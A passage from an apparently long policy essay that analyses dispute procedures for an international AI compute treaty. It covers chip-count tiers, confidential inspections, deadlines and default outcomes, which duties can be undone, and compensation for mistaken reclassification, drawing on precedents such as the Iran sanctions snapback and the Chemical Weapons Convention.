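Suppose the panel has accepted the total of 950,000 chips, and satellite images then show a closed military site with a power supply of 140 megawatts. Only the state knows what is inside, and it refuses to disclose it.

In Zalando's case, missing data counted against the company that could have collected it. There is a strong argument for applying the same rule to states, because otherwise a state could stay in the lower tier by calling its data centres military and withholding data about them. The MIRI draft contains a severe version of this rule, under which a state must switch off AI hardware if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the hardware is not doing anything prohibited.

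The objection is that states have lawful military secrets. Zalando could have kept better records of its visitors without endangering anyone. A state that opens a codebreaking centre to foreign inspectors may lose an ability it is entitled to, so its refusal to admit them is weak evidence that it is training a forbidden model. A great power would also be unlikely to join a treaty that forced it to choose between exposing such a site and shutting it down. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Their draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, although they warn that other states may consider this unfair.

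A limited version of the Zalando rule would answer much of the objection. The panel could assume the worst about how many chips a closed site contains, but assume nothing about what they do. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 140 megawatts could supply

140,000 kW / 1.4 kW = 100,000 chips

The state's total would then be 1,050,000, and the state would enter the stricter tier without anyone accusing it of a violation. The state could avoid this by showing that the site holds fewer than 50,000 chips. The assumption would need regular updating, because newer chips do more work for each kilowatt.

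The limited rule works for a threshold based on capacity. It does not help if another state claims that the site is training a banned model, because the power supply can't be used to determine what the chips are doing.

### Inspection in confidence

For that kind of claim, inspectors could examine the evidence and tell the other states only the conclusion. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council approves a visit. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both accept the team's members, who may report only information relevant to the treaty. Each state would face at most 20 such visits a year.

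But another clause of the draft undermines this protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered. A state that wanted to keep a military secret from either of them would have good reason to refuse the inspectors. The body should instead pass on a short finding, such as "fewer than 50,000 chips" or "no training run above the limit", and keep the underlying data at the site.

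Inspectors can sometimes reach such a finding without entering a building. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile factories, and weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. These measurements would give some clues about how the chips are used, but Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would probably also need cameras, monitoring devices on the chips or inspectors inside.

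Confidentiality also makes the hearing less fair, because a state that suspects its rival would have to accept a finding without seeing the data behind it, and could not point out mistakes. The treaty could partly offset this by letting that state propose tests and object to individual inspectors before the visit. If the inspected state refused a confidential visit on these terms, protecting military secrets would be a much weaker excuse, and the panel could fairly count the missing evidence against it.

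States would need to agree on these rules before the first dispute. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the IAEA did not have a model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers would probably have similar fears about their training methods.

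### Whether a rival may contest an exemption

If a panel exempts a state's weather computers or leaves the state in the lower tier, that state's rivals bear much of the risk of a mistake. They should be able to contest the decision, as Opera could contest the exemption for Microsoft's browser. The MIRI draft already lets any state raise a concern about any other.

A rival could use challenges to harass a state or learn about its data centres. A state that contests an exemption should therefore bear the burden of proof and present specific evidence that the panel has not considered, such as satellite images of new cooling equipment. The challenger should receive only the inspectors' conclusion, so that it gains little intelligence by complaining.

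The rival may also have secrets to protect. If its best evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message, it might refuse to reveal the source. The IAEA has used intelligence from governments in its work on Iran and North Korea, and in North Korea's case it responded by calling for a special inspection. Under an AI treaty, a panel could likewise accept secret intelligence as a reason to send inspectors, but it should not move a state to a stricter tier based on evidence that neither the state nor the panel can examine.

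## Deadlines, provisional obligations and default outcomes in an AI treaty

If stricter duties don't apply until a dispute about a state's tier is decided, a state that expects to lose will want to prolong the dispute. An AI treaty therefore needs rules against common stalling tactics, and it has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling.

### Ways to stall and rules against them

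| Tactic | Rule against it | Drawback of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filing late | The right to challenge ends after 30 days | A small ministry may miss the date |
| Releasing evidence in stages | One period for evidence, except for facts the state could not have known | Honest states sometimes find records late |
| Challenging again after losing | No new challenge without new facts | The panel has to decide what counts as new |
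| Blocking appointments | Standing members, with replacements who step in automatically | States lose some control over who judges them |
| Refusing to take part | The panel decides without the state | The panel hears only one side |
| Threatening to leave | A fixed final date, before any withdrawal can take effect | The state can still leave afterwards |

A single evidence period would have hurt Guinea, which won its case under the Montreal Protocol only because it could come back with reports from importers. The harm is smaller if a state can return later with new facts. The UN allows this for its sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State. Anyone on the list can ask an independent official, the Ombudsperson, to recommend their removal. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) reported eight new cases, two of them repeat requests. The office also screens requests.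 It asked for more information about one that did not properly address the criteria for being on the list, and had received no reply by the time of its report (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2016).

In a dispute about chips, there would often be new facts. If states update their registers every 90 days, a state that sells 200,000 chips can ask for the lower tier at the next update. The bar on refiling only has to stop the state from disputing the old count again.

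Blocking appointments is the most damaging tactic because it can stop every case at once, as it did at the WTO. Even one empty post can cause long delays. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reports that one request stayed in its first phase for more than ten months while the Ombudsperson's post was vacant. Before an AI treaty takes effect, its members could elect 15 panelists and 15 ranked replacements. If a seat fell vacant, the next replacement would take it without a vote. If no replacements remained, an outsider such as the president of the International Court of Justice could appoint more.

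A state that refuses to take part should not be able to hold up the case either. China did not take part when the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea in 2013. Under the UN's law of the sea convention, an outside official appointed the missing arbitrators, and the tribunal issued a ruling in 2016, which China rejected. Even without China, the tribunal had to satisfy itself that the Philippines' claims were well founded, and an AI panel should have to do the same.

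A state's threat to leave the treaty is weaker if its case ends before it can leave. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, which is long enough for a case of about 200 days. Under the four months that Finke recommends, a state that gave notice on the day of its reclassification could leave after about 120 days, possibly before the panel ruled. Four months is also shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Finke uses for comparison. If drafters want short notice, they could keep a departing state bound until its pending case ends.

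### Who gains if the deadline passes

If the panel does not rule by the deadline, the treaty could let the reclassification lapse, let it stand, or send the dispute to another body.

If the reclassification lapses, the state gains from delay. Its allies could refuse to fill seats on the panel, and the state would stay in the lower tier without having to show that the count was wrong.

If the reclassification stands, the state's rivals gain, and a rival that wants to slow the state's training runs could block appointments itself. A state that the secretariat had counted wrongly might wait for years, as Croatia did under the Kyoto Protocol.

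Sending a dispute to another body helps only if that body can decide, so a treaty still needs a default outcome in case the last body does not. The UN Security Council's *S/RES/2253* (2015) provides for such a referral in disputes over the al-Qaida sanctions list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end 60 days after a committee of Security Council members finishes considering the report, unless the whole committee agrees to keep them. If the committee disagrees, any one member can have the question sent to the Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide, and the sanctions continue in the meantime. The resolution does not make clear what happens if the Council does not decide either.

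The 60-day rule has nevertheless given the Ombudsperson a lot of influence. The committee could overturn a recommendation but had never done so as of about 2024, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

The same resolution sets different defaults for different requests. A government can release frozen money for food or rent unless the committee objects within three working days, but it needs the committee's approval to release money for extraordinary expenses. This is sensible, because releasing rent money by mistake does little damage and a family cannot wait for a committee to agree.

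Inspections also need a default outcome. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, borrows much from this convention but reverses the default. It would require consensus on its own Executive Council before an inspection, so the United States or China could block one by withholding its agreement.

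The chemical weapons rule is much better suited to an AI treaty, but its practical value is uncertain because no state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### How sanctions on Iran returned by default

The UN has used a default outcome against the wishes of two great powers. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions on the country. Any party to the deal could later report a serious breach. According to UN News (2025), the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the sanctions would return automatically.

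Russia and China can normally veto sanctions, but a veto was useless here because the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported a breach in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief on 19 September. A last attempt to extend it failed a week later, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2025), and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

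Putting the sanctions into practice has gone badly. Russia and China say that the three European countries had no right to trigger the mechanism and that all the sanctions ended in October 2025. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair, and in April 2026 the two countries apparently rejected the candidates for its panel of experts (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The panel stayed empty for a year because the Council has to agree on its members by consensus. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate for independent monitoring, though 11 members voted for it (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

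The drafters had made the return of the sanctions automatic, but not the appointment of the people who would monitor them. Under an AI treaty, inspectors should be permanent staff whose mandate needs no renewal. The ground for reimposing the sanctions, "significant non-performance", is also a matter of judgement. An AI treaty could avoid some of the argument about who may trigger the default by tying it to a number of chips, which a secretariat can count and announce.

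The European countries had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stocks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The Europeans said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer. An AI panel could similarly give a state more time only if it had already let inspectors in.

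Iran moved to suspend an agreement with nuclear inspectors after the sanctions returned, so a harsh default can reduce access to the sites that worry other states. War and the earlier American withdrawal from the nuclear deal had also damaged relations, so it is impossible to say how much the default contributed.

### Duties that can be undone

A treaty could set different defaults for different duties. It could require reporting, inspection and a pause on new large training runs immediately, since all three can end if the state wins its challenge. Duties to disclose training methods or destroy chips could wait until the final ruling, because rivals would retain any method they learned and the state would need months to replace the chips.

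The MIRI draft contains duties of both kinds, including regular registers and orders to pause a training run or give up AI hardware. Its article on disputes does not suspend any of them while a state contests a decision.

A panel can lift a pause, but the state does not get the lost time back. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it roughly doubles in 195 days (4^(195/365) ≈ 2.1), so a state wrongly paused for that long could fall well behind. The treaty could reduce this harm by letting the state proceed with a large run if inspectors approve and monitor it.

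Inspection can also do permanent harm, because inspectors remember what they see. The MIRI draft partly addresses this for training runs that need approval. Staff of the treaty's technical body may examine code and data at the training facility, but inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. Inspectors could still leak secrets from memory, but a rival could not copy an entire training program that way.

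Instead of dismantling the disputed chips, inspectors could switch them off and seal them, and the state could restart them on the day it won its challenge. If the state broke the seals, the inspectors would notice, though perhaps not until it had used the chips for several days. For a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model in that time, the treaty might have to require inspectors on site around the clock.

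Drafters should judge each duty by how much harm would remain after the panel lifts it. Before delaying a duty, they should check whether a milder version would protect other states almost as well.

### An invented dispute, day by day

The following case is illustrative, and all its costs are invented. It continues the dispute over the register that lists 1,150,000 chips, above the threshold of one million, but allegedly lists 200,000 of them twice.

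| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat notifies the state of its reclassification |
| 30 | Last day for the state to file its challenge and evidence |
| 45 | The panel finishes screening and rejects the challenge if it raises no real doubt |
| 135 | Last day for the panel's decision |
| 195 | Last day for the decision on a single appeal, limited to procedure |

Thirty days should be enough for the state to file, because it keeps the register itself. It submits the carrier's shipping papers and an order to move the chips, which together are enough to pass the screening. Inspectors then draw their sample, both sides comment on the results, and the panel rules by day 135.

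If the panel ignored the shipping papers, the state can appeal on that ground. The appeal judges should then read the papers and give the final ruling themselves. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a successful appeal would have sent the case back to the enforcement branch. Sending cases back under an AI treaty would make a fixed final date impossible to keep.

In this example, reporting and inspections cost the state $1 million a day, and the pause on training costs another $4 million a day. Disclosing its secrets and dismantling equipment would do $3 billion of lasting damage, and both are due by day 90 unless the treaty postpones them. The table compares three designs. The middle column assumes that the state belongs in the stricter tier, and the last column assumes that it does not but wins its challenge only on day 195.

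| Design | Days without reporting, inspections or a pause | Cost to a wrongly classified state |
|---|---|---|
| Full suspension, no deadline | 195 if the panel happens to keep to the timetable, 799 if the case takes as long as Zalando's, no limit if the panel lacks members | None |
| No suspension | 0 | $3.975 billion |
| Split duties | 0 | $975 million |

If the state wins on day 135 instead, its cost falls to $675 million with split duties and to $3.675 billion without any suspension. With split duties, however, the other states may have to wait 195 days for disclosure and dismantling.

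How the designs compare depends on the chance that the state is right. Suppose that it is 20 per cent. Compared with full suspension, split duties then have an expected cost to the state of $195 million (0.2 × 975). They are worth it if 195 days without safeguards would do other states more than

$195 million / 0.8 ≈ $244 million

of harm, or $1.25 million a day. For a state that really has over a million advanced chips, that seems a low bar.

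Applying every duty at once would add $600 million (0.2 × 3 billion) to the expected damage to the state. This would be better than splitting the duties only if early disclosure and dismantling prevented more than $750 million (600 / 0.8) of harm to other states. With inspectors present and the disputed chips under seal, early disclosure and dismantling would prevent much less harm than they otherwise might.

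New evidence can shift the balance during the case. If the inspectors' sample made it 60 per cent likely that the state was right, the break-even harm would rise from $1.25 million to $7.5 million a day. The panel could then reasonably lift the pause before its final ruling and keep only the cheaper duties.

Under full suspension, the state saves $5 million for every day it prolongs the case. Under split duties, it pays $5 million a day and will want a quick decision, unless it expects to lose and cares more about postponing the $3 billion. But its rivals may then prefer delay, because the pause continues until the case is decided.

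If the panel has not ruled by day 195, the reclassification should therefore stand, but replacement judges could take over with another 60 days, and the state could meanwhile resume large training runs under inspection. It would still have to report and admit inspectors, but nobody could keep its laboratories idle by leaving the panel empty. Disclosure and dismantling would wait for a ruling, however long it took.

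### If a powerful state ignores the ruling

No timetable can force the United States or China to accept a ruling. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's data centres and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That motive may not be enough. Russia and China have maintained their position on Iran despite any damage to their reputations. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Finke says the UN does not regard the withdrawal as legitimate, and it continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

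A final date still makes defiance more visible. A government that loses a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and call the matter pending. Under an AI treaty with a fixed final date and a default outcome, a government that didn't want to comply would have to refuse openly, and countries that export chips or chipmaking equipment would know when they could justifiably stop supplying it. This would put real pressure on a state that imports its chips, but less on one that designs or makes them.

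Scher and colleagues describe stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Or manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several countries, so a state that left the treaty would lose the use of its newer chips. A great power might accept such controls if its rival did the same, but it would be putting its economy at great risk, because an error or a hostile government could shut down hospitals and banks along with training runs.

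The MIRI draft sets deadlines in hours and days partly in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they sabotage or bomb a data centre. A 195-day dispute is far too long for that. Other states are likely to wait only if inspectors are on site from the start and can tell them that no dangerous training run is under way.

### Whether strict rules would keep states out

Finke argues that the more sovereignty an agreement takes from states, the less likely they are to join it and the more likely they are to break it. A government may well hesitate to sign a treaty that lets an outside panel move it to a stricter tier within months and in its absence.

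The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that strict procedures need not deter states from joining a treaty. Its 193 members include the United States, China and Russia, even though those three cannot block an inspection by their votes alone. It is weaker evidence for an AI treaty, because many armies saw little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas governments expect AI to bring wealth and military strength. The WTO's interim arbitration arrangement also suggests that states will accept strict procedures, but the United States has not joined it.

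Split duties would make joining less risky, since nobody could force a state to reveal secrets or destroy equipment before a ruling. Drafters could go further and have the stricter tier require only reports and inspections at first. A mistaken reclassification would then cost the state in the example $195 million over 195 days instead of $975 million. Members could add limits on training once the panel had handled a few cases well. This would weaken protection in the first years, which matters a great deal if AI is advancing quickly.

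Weakening the timetable would be a worse concession. A treaty that lets any reclassified state delay indefinitely might attract more members, but its stricter tier would bind only the states that did not object.

### Whether short deadlines cause mistakes

Officials who must decide by a deadline may decide badly. Some evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also reviews new medicines to deadlines. An abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that medicines approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, after allowing for other differences. However, medicines that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer.

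The FDA disputed an earlier study with a similar finding about deadlines. By the agency's count, last-minute approvals led to slightly more withdrawals, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The Harvard researchers behind the study rechecked their work and stood by it.

The two results for medicines suggest that rushing at the end does more harm than working quickly throughout. They don't prove it, because reviewers may finish the easy cases quickly and take until the deadline on the difficult ones. Counting chips is also much simpler than judging whether a medicine is safe.

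An AI treaty can reduce the rush by setting earlier deadlines within the 90 days between screening and decision. Inspectors might have to finish their sample by day 75, and the panel to send both sides a draft by day 110. The panel could get one 30-day extension if the inspectors needed it. With split duties, the extension would leave no gap in inspections, but it would cost a wrongly classified state another $150 million.

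The most useful protection against a hurried mistake is to let the panel correct it later. A state that finds new evidence on day 300 should be able to apply again, since the duties that can be undone would stay in force while the panel considered the new application.

### Repairing a mistaken reclassification

Once the panel accepts that it was wrong, the secretariat should return the state to the lower tier the same day. Inspectors should remove the seals and delete everything they collected except the corrected register. The secretariat should also publish the correction, because banks and chip suppliers may have treated the state as a greater risk.

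The al-Qaida list is some evidence that an international body can reverse its own decisions. By late 2021 the committee had granted 65 of the 88 requests for removal that had completed the process, or 74 per cent, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021). Some of those listings may have been correct when made, since people may have cut their ties to the groups afterwards. Removing a person from a list is also easier than making up for months of lost AI research.

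Compensation is rarer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should bear some of the cost, but this does not cover honest mistakes. If a treaty allowed claims for damages, as EU law does, a state would struggle to prove that the decision had caused its losses, as BdM Banca did. It would also have to show the value of a training run that never happened.

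A fixed daily rate would avoid that argument. Members could agree in advance on a payment for each day of wrongly imposed duties. At the rates in the example, 195 days would come to $975 million. If 40 members shared the cost and a mistake of this size happened once every five years, each would pay about $4.9 million a year on average. The money should come from a separate fund, because a panel that had to pay from its own budget would have a reason not to admit its errors. A state that knowingly supplied false evidence against a rival should repay the fund.

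The state should receive no compensation for days of delay that it caused, for example by answering the inspectors late. Otherwise it might prolong a case it expected to win. Even full compensation would not restore a lead over competitors who kept training during the pause, which is another reason for the panel to lift the pause as soon as the evidence favours the state.
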